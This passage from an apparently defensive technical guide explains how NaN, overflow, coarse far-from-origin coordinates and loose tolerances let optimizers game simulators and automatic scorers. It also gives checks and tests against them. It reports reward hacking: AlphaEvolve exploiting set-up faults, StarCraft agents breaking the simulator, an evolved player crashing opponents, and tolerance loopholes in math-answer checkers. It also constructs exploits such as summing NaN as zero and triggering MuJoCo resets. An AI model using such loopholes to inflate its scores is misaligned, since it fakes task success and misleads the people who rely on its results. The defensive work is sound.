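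A NaN penalty does less damage under tournament selection, which picks a few candidates at random and copies the best of them. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) used tournaments of five. Suppose the program takes the first contestant as the provisional winner and replaces it whenever another has a lower penalty. A contestant with a NaN penalty then wins if it comes first and loses otherwise. Its chance of winning is one in five, the same as an average candidate's, so selection neither spreads the NaN nor removes it.

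Functions that skip missing values are worse, because producing NaN can then improve a candidate's score. Feldt's scorer summed the penalties over 25 test landings. Suppose a candidate does perfectly on 20 landings and gets a penalty of 1,000 on each of the other five, for a total of 5,000. If it produces NaN on those five instead, NumPy's ordinary sum returns NaN, but nansum counts each NaN as 0 and returns a perfect total. An optimizer could improve its score by replacing one large penalty at a time with NaN, without having to replace all five at once.

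### What simulators do with a broken state

MuJoCo, a physics engine that many reinforcement-learning experiments use, checks its state on every step. If a position, velocity or acceleration is NaN or larger than 10^10 in magnitude, MuJoCo writes a warning, returns the model to its default pose, sets the clock to zero and continues. Users can turn this reset off. If a control input is bad, MuJoCo writes a warning and sets all the controls to zero.

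Gymnasium, a library of training environments, checks for invalid states differently in each task. Its Ant environment, a four-legged walker, ends the episode unless every value in the state is finite and the torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre high. Hopper, a one-legged robot, ends the episode unless its height and lean are in range and its other values lie between −100 and 100. NaN fails those comparisons, so Hopper needs no separate test for it. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never ends an episode early and has no test for finite values.

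By default, MuJoCo's reset happens before Gymnasium's tests run. The reset state is finite and its default pose counts as healthy, so the episode continues. The tests can catch a non-finite value only if it appears after MuJoCo's last check in a step.

An agent could benefit from triggering a silent reset. In Hopper, the agent receives 1 point for every step in which the robot stays healthy, plus the forward movement divided by the step length of 0.008 seconds, minus a small penalty for effort. The movement rewards add up to the robot's net forward movement divided by 0.008, so a reset to the start cancels all the distance reward so far. Suppose that the robot has moved 0.1 metres and is about to fall at step 200 of 1,000. A reset loses the agent 12.5 points but lets it earn up to 800 more for staying healthy. If the robot has already moved 10 metres, the reset loses 1,250 points and is much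 less attractive.

This example is constructed, but the reward for staying healthy is a strong incentive. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) argues that a constant reward of 1 per step, together with the rule that ends unhealthy episodes, would be enough for Hopper to learn to hop forward, because the robot can't stay up by standing still or hopping backwards.

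To exploit the reset, an agent would also need a way to cause it. MuJoCo limits Hopper's motor commands to between −1 and 1, so a huge command would not work, and the agent would need to find something like an unstable contact with the ground. A reset is easy to spot in a log of positions if the robot has travelled some way, because the robot jumps back to the start in one step.

Ending the episode is safer than resetting it, but only if the final reward is set correctly. If a task deducts a point for every step until the agent reaches a goal, an agent that cannot reach the goal loses fewer points by crashing early with a final reward of 0 than by carrying on.

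### Reported cases

There is little published evidence that learning agents have gained from NaN or infinity, and most of it is anecdotal. Feldt's case is the clearest example involving overflow, but its mechanism is uncertain.

The closest related case, also described by Lehman and colleagues, comes from a 1997 class competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One student's evolved player chose its moves through units with an exponential activation function, which could produce enormous coordinates. It evolved to make a very distant move immediately, which won many games because the opponents' programs ran out of memory trying to expand their boards to include the move, then crashed and forfeited. The arithmetic worked correctly, but the competition's rules rewarded a player for crashing its opponent.

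An evolved agent playing the Atari game Q*bert caused a real overflow but did not benefit from it. The agent found a bug that let it collect points almost without limit, and the game's counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times. The reported score was nearly a million, against a previous record of about 24,000. A scorer that read only the final display would have recorded at most 99,999, so the overflow could only have lowered the agent's score.

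*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 more anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. In a benchmark based on the game StarCraft II, agents received reward for damaging enemy shields, so they let the shields regenerate and damaged them again. After the designers closed that loophole, the agents broke the simulator itself. Trained agents do reach broken states, although a simulator can break for many reasons besides its number format.

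The measured evidence on non-finite values is about failed training. Bjorck, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Precision Reinforcement Learning*, ran soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on six simulated control tasks, and every run crashed when they simply switched it to half precision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists ordinary causes of NaN in training, including wrongly scaled observations, invalid log-probabilities and value targets that grow without limit.

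Gradient-based training is probably a poor way to find NaN exploits, because a NaN reward produces a NaN gradient, and one update can then turn every weight in the policy into NaN. An infinite reward has the same effect once the algorithm subtracts an average that is also infinite. Gradient-based training can still exploit an error that results in an ordinary number, such as Feldt's zero or a MuJoCo reset. Evolutionary search and search guided by a language model keep the score separate from the candidate, so an infinite score does not damage the candidate that earned it. Explicit checks are therefore more important in scorers for these methods.

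### Writing the checks

The first checks should go where values pass from the candidate to the simulator, from the simulator to the scorer, and from the scorer to the optimizer. At each of these points, the program should reject NaN and infinity before clipping any values, because clipping can hide them.

Each requirement should then state what counts as passing. "Pass if force <= limit" rejects a NaN force, whereas "fail if force > limit" accepts it. Writing the check the first way takes no extra work and still catches NaN if someone forgets to test for it separately.

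A rejected run should get a finite score below anything that a completed run can earn. Otherwise, a candidate that is doing badly can gain by crashing. An infinite penalty ranks the run correctly but makes any average that includes it useless. A score of 0 is often the wrong choice. Bjorck and colleagues gave 0 to runs that crashed on non-finite actions, which was right for their tasks because the rewards there are never negative. With Feldt's penalties, 0 would have been a perfect score. Replacing NaN with 0, a common repair, carries the same risk. Bjorck and colleagues tried it inside training, together with replacing infinities by the largest half-precision numbers, and the agents still performed poorly.

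The program should also log the failure and save the candidate, the random seed and the last finite state, so that someone can repeat the run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a short monitoring function that reports any named array containing NaN, infinity or a value above a threshold, which is one million by default. The threshold is useful because values often grow for some time before they overflow. As the race car shows, logging alone is not enough, and a non-finite value should also turn the operators' flag red.

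Programmers can prevent many overflows by capping magnitudes before squaring them. In single precision, the square of anything above about 1.8 × 10^19 overflows, and real braking forces are far smaller. The cap has to be higher than every limit that the scorer enforces, or it will turn violations into passes. A program can also compute the length of a vector without large squares. Bjorck and colleagues compute √(a² + b²), for positive a and b, by dividing the smaller number by the larger, squaring the ratio, adding 1, taking the square root and multiplying by the larger. They needed this to stop small squares from underflowing, but it also stops large ones from overflowing.

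The checks themselves need tests with values they must reject. In Feldt's 1999 paper, none of 400 evolved programs exceeded the cable's limit of 360 kilonewtons, and he suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. He may well be right, but a broken check could also report no violations. A tester can distinguish the two cases by giving the check 400 kilonewtons, infinity and NaN.

A deployed controller needs a safe fallback command for when a calculation overflows or produces NaN. A scorer can discard the bad run, but a controller must still act, and shutting down may be dangerous, as it was for the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

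### Compilers that delete the checks

Correct source code may not protect against overflow and NaN, because the C compilers GCC and Clang have an option, -ffinite-math-only, that lets them assume no value is ever NaN or infinite. The more familiar -ffast-math includes it, as does GCC's -Ofast. Programmers use these options for speed, often without knowing about this assumption.

If the compiler assumes that NaN never occurs, it can treat any test for NaN as false and remove it along with the code that handles the failure. This applies to the library function isnan and to the traditional test x != x, which is true only for NaN. The compiler can also replace "not (speed <= limit)" with "speed > limit", because the two are equivalent for all finite numbers, and the check then no longer stops on NaN.

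Python programs can have this problem too. NumPy's own tests normally work, but Numba, which compiles Python functions to machine code, has a fastmath setting that makes the same assumption.

The safest remedy is to compile the scorer and its checks without these options. If speed matters, the simulator can keep some of the other fast-math options, and adding -fno-finite-math-only after -ffast-math restores the handling of NaN and infinity. Some programs instead copy the number's bits into an integer and test whether the exponent bits are all 1, the pattern for infinity and NaN. The compiler is less likely to remove this test, but the result isn't guaranteed if the NaN comes from code compiled on the assumption that NaN and infinity don't occur. The test suite should run on the optimized build that people use, and it should read its NaN from a file at run time, because the compiler may evaluate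 a check on a constant NaN at compile time and hide the problem.

### Formats that saturate

Converting a number to a low-precision format can hide an overflow from a test for finite values. E4M3, an 8-bit floating-point format for machine learning, has a largest value of 448 and no infinity. When a program converts a larger number to E4M3, the result is NaN or 448, depending on the conversion mode. The saturating mode returns 448, so the test doesn't detect the overflow.

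Suppose a scorer stores forces in this format, in kilonewtons. Feldt's limit of 360 rounds to 352. A force of 600 and a force of one million both become 448, so both still fail the check, but an optimizer gets no information about which is worse. If the limit is 500, it also becomes 448. A force of 600 then equals the limit and passes, even if the test is written so that NaN fails. Saturation can also remove a later warning, because subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN, but 448 − 448 gives 0.

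Half precision can cause the same failure without saturation. If the scorer stores the limit in newtons, its value of 360,000 exceeds the largest half-precision number and becomes infinity. Every force, including an infinite one, is then within the limit.

The scorer should therefore make its comparisons in single or double precision, before any conversion to a smaller format, and check that the limits are finite. If only the converted values are available, it can count how many equal the format's largest value. A few may be genuine, but a high count usually means that the format has saturated.

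## Keeping simulations accurate far from the coordinate origin

Floating-point spacing grows with distance from zero, so a simulated body moves on a coarser grid far from the coordinate origin. Its position can be finite and pass every range check, yet still be too coarse to describe its motion. Moving a robot and all its surroundings 100 km east would change nothing in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it can change how fast the robot moves. A scorer that rewards distance travelled may then reward the robot for its location.

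### What fails at each distance

At each time step, most physics engines multiply a body's velocity by the length of the step and add the result to its position. If that increment is less than half the spacing between adjacent floating-point numbers at that position, it is lost to absorption and the body doesn't move. The third column of the table gives the minimum speed a body needs to move when the simulation runs at 240 steps a second.

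The fourth column gives the speed at which the engine pushes two parts connected by a joint back together after rounding opens a gap of one floating-point spacing between them. It assumes that the engine closes 20 per cent of any gap in each step. The engine makes this correction even though no force has pulled the parts apart.

| Distance from origin | Spacing | Slowest motion | False speed at a joint | What fails first |
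|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.00012 mm | 0.014 mm/s | 0.006 mm/s | Nothing at everyday scales |
| 1 km | 0.061 mm | 7.3 mm/s | 2.9 mm/s | Slow motion, such as creeping and settling |
| 10 km | 0.98 mm | 12 cm/s | 4.7 cm/s | Joints, contacts and close-up rendering |
| 100 km | 7.8 mm | 94 cm/s | 38 cm/s | Motion at walking speed; jitter is plain to see |
| 1,000 km | 6.25 cm | 7.5 m/s | 3 m/s | Nearly everything on a human scale |

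Engines often compute contact forces from overlaps of a millimetre or less, so at about 10 km one rounding can create or remove a contact. The exact order of failures depends on the engine. MuJoCo, for instance, uses double precision by default and stores joint angles instead of each part's position, so its joints can't separate in this way.

The spacing between representable positions depends on the size of each coordinate separately. A robot on flat ground at x = 100 km has a coarse x but a precise height, so it can stand firmly on the ground but move along x in jumps. On a planet with the origin at its centre, all three coordinates may be large. Frozen Fractal's *Around The World, Part 14*, a developer's account of a sailing game on an Earth-sized planet, notes that the grid of positions does not line up with the planet's surface, so moving a ship sideways can also move it up or down.

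Shorter time steps make this problem worse because each increment is smaller, even though they usually make a simulation more accurate. At 960 steps a second, a body 100 km from the origin needs a speed of 3.75 m/s to move at all. Changing the unit from metres to millimetres doesn't help, as Frozen Fractal points out, because the coordinates become 1,000 times larger and their rounding errors grow with them.

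Game developers put the practical limit at a few kilometres from the origin. *Large world coordinates*, a page in the manual for the free game engine Godot, recommends staying within about 4 km for first-person games, 8 km for third-person games and 33 km for games viewed from above. DOTS Traffic City's *Floating Origin*, which documents an add-on for the Unity game engine, reports jittering characters and collision failures beyond 3 to 5 km. These rules of thumb reflect what players notice, so a scorer that measures small differences may need a tighter limit.

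Whether jitter is visible also depends on how close the camera's view is. Analytical Graphics, Inc., which makes the satellite-modelling program STK, describes a space shuttle that looked steady from far away but jittered when the viewer zoomed in. A policy that learns from camera images could therefore receive worse observations than a person checking a wide view would suspect.

Published figures for the spacing are sometimes wrong. *World origin shifting*, from coherence, a company that makes networking software for games, gives a spacing of 1 metre at 1,000 km, but the spacing doesn't reach 1 metre until about 8,400 km. Calculating it from the nearest power of two below the coordinate is safer.

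### A body that is stuck or too fast

At x = 100 km, neighbouring single-precision positions are 7.8125 mm apart. At 240 steps a second, a body moving at 0.9 m/s should advance 3.75 mm per step, but that is less than half the spacing, so the body never moves. At 1 m/s it should advance about 4.17 mm, which is more than half the spacing, so it advances 7.8125 mm per step and its measured speed is 1.875 m/s.

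In this constructed example, the switch comes at 0.9375 m/s. Between that speed and 2.8125 m/s, every body's position advances at 1.875 m/s. A reward for distance therefore credits a body with nearly twice its true speed at the bottom of the range and two-thirds of it at the top. If the score also penalizes effort, the best speed within the range is just above the threshold.

Most training episodes are too short for an agent to walk 100 km, which at 1 m/s takes almost 28 hours of simulated time, or 24 million steps. The risk is greater if agents can fly or choose where they start, or if a designer imports terrain in map coordinates, which often run to hundreds of kilometres. At 131,072 m the spacing between floating-point values doubles, and a body moving at 1 m/s stops.

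If the simulator records velocity, the scorer can easily detect the fault by adding up velocity times step length and comparing the total with the change in position. Here they would differ by a factor of almost two.

A similar pattern appears in a Godot forum thread, *Velocity.x is being smoothly incremented in script but is very choppy*. A user's spaceship gained speed along both axes. Its y position changed immediately, but its x position did not change until the x velocity passed some threshold. This would happen if the x position were much larger than the y position, but the report is anecdotal and the cause may have been something else.

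### The Deep Space Kraken

In *Kerbal Space Program*, players build rockets from separate parts and fly them around a miniature solar system. In the forum post *How do I stop spinning*, Trekkin (2012) complained that a large rocket flipped end over end above about 10 km/s, even with its engines off. Other players said the spinning began near 9 km/s and found that it affected ships with many parts most. The fault, which players called the Deep Space Kraken, also broke some ships apart.

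The release notes for version 0.17 of Kerbal Space Program list a fix for "numerical inaccuracy at very high velocities (the "Space Kraken" bug)". In Unity's *Kerbal your enthusiasm* (2013), lead developer Felipe Falanghe called floating-point imprecision an "ongoing battle" in almost every area of the game.

According to the player-written *Deep Space Kraken* page on the Kerbal Space Program Wiki, high speeds led to rounding errors that put parts slightly out of place, and the physics engine then treated the parts as colliding or breaking off. The page says that the game originally moved the ship through space, and that the fix moved space around the ship instead. Before the fix came out, a player in Trekkin's thread wrote, slightly differently, that the game already shifted the ship's position towards the origin and that the developers planned to do the same with its velocity. The player's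 account fits the release notes better, since they mention velocity and not distance.

It also fits the arithmetic. At 10,000 m/s, neighbouring single-precision speeds are about 1 mm/s apart, so rounding can make the speeds of two joined parts differ by up to that amount when they should be equal. At 50 steps a second, that is a false acceleration of up to 0.05 m/s². The error is small, but it can recur at every joint in every step, which may be why large ships did worse. Shifting the position doesn't reduce the error, because the velocity stays the same.

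The fix, named Krakensbane, shifts the velocity too. According to the *Krakensbane Class Reference* for Kerbal Space Program 1.12.4, the game stores the velocity of a moving reference frame in double precision. When the ship goes too fast relative to that frame, the game adds the excess to the frame's velocity and subtracts it from the velocity of every vessel under full physics simulation. The floating-origin code then moves everything outside the frame to compensate for the frame's motion. A ship in orbit is thus almost at rest in the physics engine.

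The Kerbal Space Program Wiki's *API:Krakensbane* gives the speed limit as 750 m/s, but version 1.12.4 of the game uses 5 m/s. Adjacent single-precision speeds are 0.06 mm/s apart at 750 m/s and 0.0005 mm/s apart at 5 m/s.

The moving frame also caused problems. According to the wiki, a ship could now break other vessels by passing close to them at high speed, because the game had transferred its speed to them. In *Developer Insights #10*, Dodd describes another problem, which he encountered as physics engineer on the sequel. A 2-metre capsule at 1,000 m/s travels 20 metres in a step of 0.02 seconds, so it can pass through the ground between two steps. The usual remedy is to predict collisions from the capsule's velocity. In the moving frame, however, the ground moves toward the capsule, and the physics engine had no record of the ground's velocity. Dodd's team therefore made the game switch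 back to a frame where the ground is still whenever a collision is likely.

Players also exploited such faults. Kerbal Space Program Wiki's *Kraken Drive* describes assemblies that use false forces between parts to propel a ship indefinitely without fuel. In the forum thread *Krakensbane velocities?*, a player reports that one of these drives worked only above about 750 m/s and stopped the ship below that speed. This threshold matches the older Krakensbane limit, which suggests that the drive depended on the moving frame. The evidence is anecdotal, and people found these drives, but an automatic search for fuel-efficient rockets would also favor them.

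### Moving the origin

Thorne (2005), in *Using a Floating Origin to Improve Fidelity and Performance*, gave the name "spatial jitter" to the effects that appear far from the origin of a virtual world. His remedy, the continuous floating origin, keeps the viewer at the origin. When the viewer walks forward, the program moves the world backwards by the same amount, so nearby objects always have small coordinates.

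The simplest version of this method subtracts each step of the viewer's movement from every object's single-precision position. This only moves the rounding problem to distant objects. If the viewer walks at 0.9 m/s towards a mountain 100 km away, the mountain's coordinate never changes, although nearby objects approach normally. To prevent this, the program must keep a more precise record of positions and recompute the local positions from it.

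A periodic origin shift takes less computation. The player moves through ordinary coordinates until it passes a threshold, and the program then subtracts the same offset from everything in a single frame. In a Unity forum thread that Jawsarn started, one user explains that physics engines store objects' positions in structures that speed up collision detection, and the engine must update these structures whenever the whole world moves. He therefore recommends shifting only every 10 km. At that distance, the spacing between representable positions is almost 1 mm, so a training simulator would need a shorter interval.

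Thorne objects in the same thread that precision varies between shifts. He estimates the error as 3.4 times the distance times the machine epsilon (the spacing just above 1) and says that at 1,024 metres it is 3,481.6 times larger than at the origin. But 3,481.6 is the error measured in machine epsilons, not its ratio to the error at the origin, and in single precision it comes to about 0.4 mm. Whether that matters depends on the task.

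Shifting the origin can also introduce errors in the positions of objects that the player leaves behind. Suppose an object is at x = 0.1 m and the program shifts the origin by 4,096 m. The object is now at about −4,095.9 m, where representable values are 0.24 mm apart. If the player returns and the program reverses the shift, the object can be up to 0.12 mm from where it started. Programs can avoid this by keeping the original positions and computing each shifted position from them.

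Scorers have to account for the shifts. A player in *Question on Krakensbane* warns that one can't compare a ship's positions at two different times, because the origin may have moved in between. At 240 steps a second, a 4,096 m shift within one step looks like a speed of 983 km/s. If a scorer rewards top speed, an agent can win by crossing the threshold that triggers a shift. The scorer should add the total shift back in double precision before it measures anything.

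A single floating origin cannot be close to two players who are hundreds of kilometres apart, and the same limit applies when training several agents in one world. A Unity employee in Jawsarn's thread therefore called floating origins unworkable for most multiplayer games. Thorne replied that each player can have a separate origin. That works for what each player's own machine draws, but a server that simulates everyone still has to relate the origins to one another. The employee concluded that the method needs more precise underlying positions.

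### Storing positions more precisely

A simulation can get more precision by dividing the world into sectors. Each position consists of an integer sector number and a single-precision offset within the sector. To find the distance between two objects, the program subtracts the sector numbers, multiplies by the sector size and adds the difference between the offsets. With sectors of 1,024 m and offsets from −512 to 512 m, the spacing between adjacent representable offsets is at most 0.031 mm, and 32-bit sector numbers cover more than two trillion metres in each direction.

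*Floating Origin (Huge Scenes Support)*, a page in the documentation for the web graphics library Babylon.js, suggests a similar scheme with regions of up to about 10,000 units. Such schemes need extra code wherever two objects interact, especially across a boundary. The local origin also has to be close to the objects that use it. Dodd's team positioned the space centre relative to the centre of its planet, 600 km below. At that distance, representable coordinates are 6.25 cm apart, and objects on the ground jittered until the team added a local origin on the surface.

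Integer coordinates have the same spacing everywhere. A 64-bit integer that counts micrometres covers about 9 trillion metres in each direction. Very slow bodies can still get stuck, but the threshold is the same everywhere (0.12 mm/s at 240 steps a second), so an agent gains nothing by moving further out. The main drawback is that positions must be converted, because physics engines and graphics hardware take floating-point numbers as input. Squaring can also cause errors, since the square of any distance above about 3,037 m, measured in micrometres, overflows a signed 64-bit integer and may wrap around. A program should subtract positions as integers, then convert the difference to floating point before squaring it.

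Double precision requires the fewest changes to the program's logic. At 100 km from the origin, the spacing between representable positions falls from 7.8 mm to about 0.000000015 mm, and two agents can be far apart in the same world without either losing accuracy. To use double precision in Godot, developers have to recompile the engine and rebuild any extensions. Godot's manual advises that the server and all players of a networked game use the same kind of build. Frozen Fractal adds that vectors take up twice the memory and that a processor can handle only half as many numbers at once.

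Graphics hardware can also limit precision. Godot's developers moved a test scene 10,000 km from the origin, where single-precision positions are 1 metre apart, and the character jumped from point to point. Switching the engine to double precision made no visible difference, because the engine still converted positions to single precision before sending them to the graphics processor. Some graphics processors handle double precision slowly or not at all, so the developers split each large coordinate into two single-precision numbers, the rounded coordinate and the remainder. The processor uses both to calculate an object's position relative to the camera. With this change, the scene looked as it did at the origin. The method does not help custom graphics code that calculates in world coordinates, or a single model the size of a planet.

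Unreal Engine 5 also stores world positions in double precision by default, so users don't have to recompile the engine, but its graphics code needs a similar workaround.

As a compromise, Frozen Fractal's game stores each object's position in double precision, subtracts the player's position, and gives the engine the result in single precision. The game's rules can therefore use fixed coordinates, and only the values passed to the engine are relative to the player. A training simulator could similarly give each agent a local origin, provided that agents close enough to touch share one.

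### Thousands of environments in one world

Training on a graphics processor often means simulating thousands of copies of a task at once. Nvidia's Isaac Gym lays them out on a grid in a single world, so each copy has different coordinates. MJX, the version of MuJoCo for such hardware, instead keeps a separate state for each copy, so they can all use the same coordinates.

A simulation might place 4,096 environments in a 64 by 64 grid, 5 metres apart. If the first is at the origin, the last row and column are at 315 m, where adjacent single-precision values are 0.031 mm apart, 256 times the spacing between 1 and 2 metres. This coarser spacing affects the 1,392 environments, about a third, that have at least one coordinate above 256 m. Centring the grid on the origin reduces the largest coordinate to 157.5 m and halves the largest spacing.

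These errors are small. At 240 steps a second, a body in the last column gets stuck only if it moves slower than 3.7 mm/s. A body moving at a steady 1 m/s advances at 1.0034 m/s there, about 0.3% too fast. At other speeds it may advance too slowly, and if the speed varies, much of the error averages out. The errors would probably not harm most walking tasks, but identical copies with the same random seed will diverge. If the environments were 50 metres apart, the last column would be at 3,150 m and bodies there would get stuck below 2.9 cm/s, which is enough to affect a slow grasp or a robot trying to stand still.

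An optimizer can exploit these errors only if it can also select for location. A policy that runs in every environment can't choose a favourable place unless its observations reveal where it is. World coordinates would reveal that, so designers should subtract each environment's origin from the observations. An evolutionary search is more vulnerable if it tests each candidate in a fixed slot, because a good slot can then raise the same candidate's score every time. Randomly reassigning the slots in each generation removes that advantage.

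### The translation test

A tester can check whether location affects a result by repeating the same run at several origins, each time adding the same offset to everything that has a position, including the terrain, goals, cameras and any boundaries the scorer uses. Every starting coordinate has to be a multiple of the largest spacing in the test so that rounding does not alter the starting layout. For offsets of whole metres up to 100 km, multiples of 1/128 m are sufficient.

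Here is the test applied to the body from the constructed example, which travels in a straight line for 10 seconds:

| Starting position | Distance at 0.9 m/s | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 m | 10.00 m |
| 1 km | 8.94 m | 9.96 m |
| 10 km | 9.38 m | 9.38 m |
| 100 km | 0 m | 18.75 m |
| 200 km | 0 m | 0 m |

At 10 km, the scorer can't tell the two speeds apart, even though both bodies move and neither looks broken.

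Real simulations are harder to compare. A difference of one micrometre can grow until a walking robot falls to the other side, so trajectories from two origins may separate even if both are accurate enough. The tester should first replay a fixed list of actions to see how soon the trajectories separate, and then let the policy react normally. At each origin, they should make perhaps 20 or more runs from slightly different starting positions and compare the spread of scores. Differences between origins matter if they are larger than those between runs at the same origin.

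It helps to test an ordinary candidate as well as the winner of the search. If both do worse far from the origin, the simulator is too coarse there. If only the winner does worse after the tester moves it to the origin, and so loses its lead, it was probably relying on the rounding at its old location.

Errors that come from velocity, like the Kraken, need a different test from a shift in position. The tester adds the same constant velocity to everything, including the ground and the air, and again compares the outcomes. Neither test reveals a clock's loss of precision as it runs, or errors that are equally large everywhere, such as the time-stepping errors that Karl Sims's swimming creatures exploited. Random rounding can expose some rounding errors that both tests miss.

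## Setting tolerances in automatic scorers

Suppose two circles have radii 0.1 and 0.2 and their centres are 0.3 apart. In exact arithmetic they touch without overlapping, but in double precision 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, so a scorer that requires the distance to be at least the sum of the radii rejects the pair. To avoid this, programmers add a tolerance, an amount by which a candidate may miss a requirement and still pass. Rounding causes a miss of about 6 × 10^-17 here, but typical tolerances are many orders of magnitude larger, and an optimizer can use the difference to raise its score.

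### Absolute and relative tolerance

With an absolute tolerance t, a scorer accepts a value a in place of the expected value b if |a − b| ≤ t. With a relative tolerance t, the scorer accepts a if |a − b| ≤ t × |b|, so the permitted error grows with the magnitude of b.

| Expected value | Accepted with absolute tolerance 0.01 | Accepted with relative tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0 only |
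| 0.001 | −0.009 to 0.011 | 0.0009999 to 0.0010001 |
| 1 | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.9999 to 1.0001 |
| 10,000 | 9,999.99 to 10,000.01 | 9,999 to 10,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999.99 to 1,000,000.01 | 999,900 to 1,000,100 |

An absolute tolerance can be too loose for small values, where it may accept the wrong sign, and a relative one can be too loose for large values. Many libraries add the two. By default, NumPy's isclose function accepts a if |a − b| ≤ 10^-8 + 10^-5 × |b|. The first term keeps the test from becoming impossibly strict near zero, but it also makes 10^-9 and 2 × 10^-9 count as close.

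A relative tolerance should scale with the expected value, never with the candidate's. An infinite candidate value a passes the test |a − b| ≤ t × |a|, where b is the expected value, because both sides are infinite.

### Packing 26 circles into a square

A common test problem for automated search is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites programs and a scorer selects which versions to keep, reached a sum of 2.63586276 with zero tolerance. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, checks overlaps and the edges of the square with an absolute tolerance of 10^-6.

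Adding 5 × 10^-7 to every radius in a valid packing makes touching circles overlap by 10^-6, which the scorer's tolerance allows, and increases the sum of the radii by 26 × 5 × 10^-7 = 1.3 × 10^-5. The circles then stick out of the square by only half the permitted amount, so the whole arrangement can also be enlarged by one part in a million, which uses the other half and adds another 0.26 × 10^-5.

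A candidate can gain at most that total, about 1.56 × 10^-5. This is because subtracting 5 × 10^-7 from every radius in any packing the scorer accepts leaves circles that don't overlap and that fit in a square of side 1.000001. The sum of the reduced radii is therefore at most 1.000001 times the best valid sum for the original square.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe a similar search system from Sakana AI that found a packing with a radius sum of 2.635983099 using OpenEvolve's scorer. They then reduced every radius by 10^-8, which made the packing pass AlphaEvolve's exact check and lowered the sum to 2.635982839.

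The tolerance did not produce this record. The repaired packing beats AlphaEvolve's by about 1.2 × 10^-4, nearly eight times the most that the tolerance could have added. Shrinking each radius by 10^-8 was enough to repair the packing, so no two circles had overlapped by more than 2 × 10^-8, a fiftieth of the permitted amount. The original packing would also have passed with a tolerance of 10^-7. Overlaps this small look more like error left by a numerical optimizer that stops when its constraints nearly hold than like the result of a search exploiting the scorer.

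A separate ShinkaEvolve run that used the exact check throughout reached 2.63597770931127. This also beats AlphaEvolve's result but is about 5 × 10^-6 below the repaired packing, and the search needed more candidates to reach it. Lange and colleagues conclude that a search can use a relaxed version of a problem and repair the result afterwards. Their comparison supports this, but two runs are too few to show how much the tolerance helped.

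The method of repair matters when results are very close. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.63598308 for its own system and lists ShinkaEvolve at its repaired value. The gap is about 2.4 × 10^-7, but the repair alone had lowered ShinkaEvolve's result by 2.6 × 10^-7. A more careful repair might have closed the gap, so these figures don't show which system found the better arrangement. Both systems clearly beat AlphaEvolve's figure. Wang and colleagues note that their packings would still beat it if every radius were reduced by 10^-6, which is enough to repair any packing that OpenEvolve's scorer accepts.

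Tolerance matters less when the improvements are large. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) used zero tolerance and claimed ten new records for packings of 101 to 114 circles. The smallest improvement was 0.125, more than 2,000 times what a tolerance of 10^-6 could add for that packing. A simple starting program beat all ten old records before the language model changed anything, so those records were probably weak. For 26 and 32 circles, the system matched or came within 10^-6 of the existing records but did not beat them. OpenEvolve's tolerance could have made the same packings look like new records.

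A tolerance should therefore be small in terms of its effect on the score. The tolerance on each constraint can look negligible, but the gains add up over all the circles, and the total has to be small compared with the differences in score between candidates.

### Checking answers to mathematics problems

Developers often train language models on mathematics problems by having a program compare each answer with the correct one and using the result as the reward. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four such answer checkers in September 2026. One of them compares the answers first as text, then as numbers with a relative tolerance of 10^-4, and finally as algebraic expressions.

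Xin gave the checkers answers that were wrong by exactly 1. The checker with the relative tolerance rejected all 1,081 answers for which the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 for which it was 10,000 or more. This is because its tolerance is 10^-4 times the correct value, which reaches 1 at 10,000. The other three checkers accepted none of the wrong answers.

Over all 1,287 answers, the acceptance rate was 16.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 14.1 to 18.1). The rate depended on the size of the answers, so a set of problems with small answers would have had a rate of zero, and one with large answers a rate of 100 per cent.

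A model could learn to exploit such a rule without finding a bug. Rounding a number to five significant digits changes it by at most 0.005 per cent, which is within the tolerance, so a model that estimates large integers to five digits would always get full reward. If the correct answer is 1,000,000, the checker accepts 201 different integers. Xin tested only the checkers and trained no models, so the audit proves that the loophole exists but not that any model has used it.

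A checker that compares answers exactly has no tolerance for an optimizer to exploit. If the correct answer is an integer, the checker should compare integers without first converting them to floating point, because 2^53 and 2^53 + 1 convert to the same double-precision number. A tolerance makes sense only when the problem asks for an approximation, and the problem should then state the required accuracy.

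Stricter checkers can reject correct answers. In Xin's tests, three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer, but one of them accepted only 53.8 per cent of correct answers in rewritten form. Most of its mistakes came from differences in spaces and punctuation, so a numerical tolerance would not have prevented them.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which it exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem. In one example, the scorer should require a function to be positive everywhere but checks it only at selected points.

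A scorer that checks whether a function is positive only at sample points can miss negative values between them, even with exact arithmetic. For example, 0.01 − sin²(10πx) equals 0.01 at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, but falls to −0.99 between those points. To rule this out, the scorer needs a bound L on how steep the function can be. If the points are h apart, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below the smaller of two neighbouring values, so the scorer can require every checked value to exceed Lh/2.

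Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. If a scorer counts distances as equal when they differ by less than 10^-9, an optimizer can bunch four vertices within 10^-9 of one another, and the scorer will count them as equidistant from every other point. To prevent this, the researchers fixed the polygon's diameter at 1 and divided the error by the square of its shortest side. Bunching the vertices still reduces the error, but it also makes the divisor tiny, so it no longer improves the score. AlphaEvolve found polygons with three equidistant vertices for each vertex but none with four.

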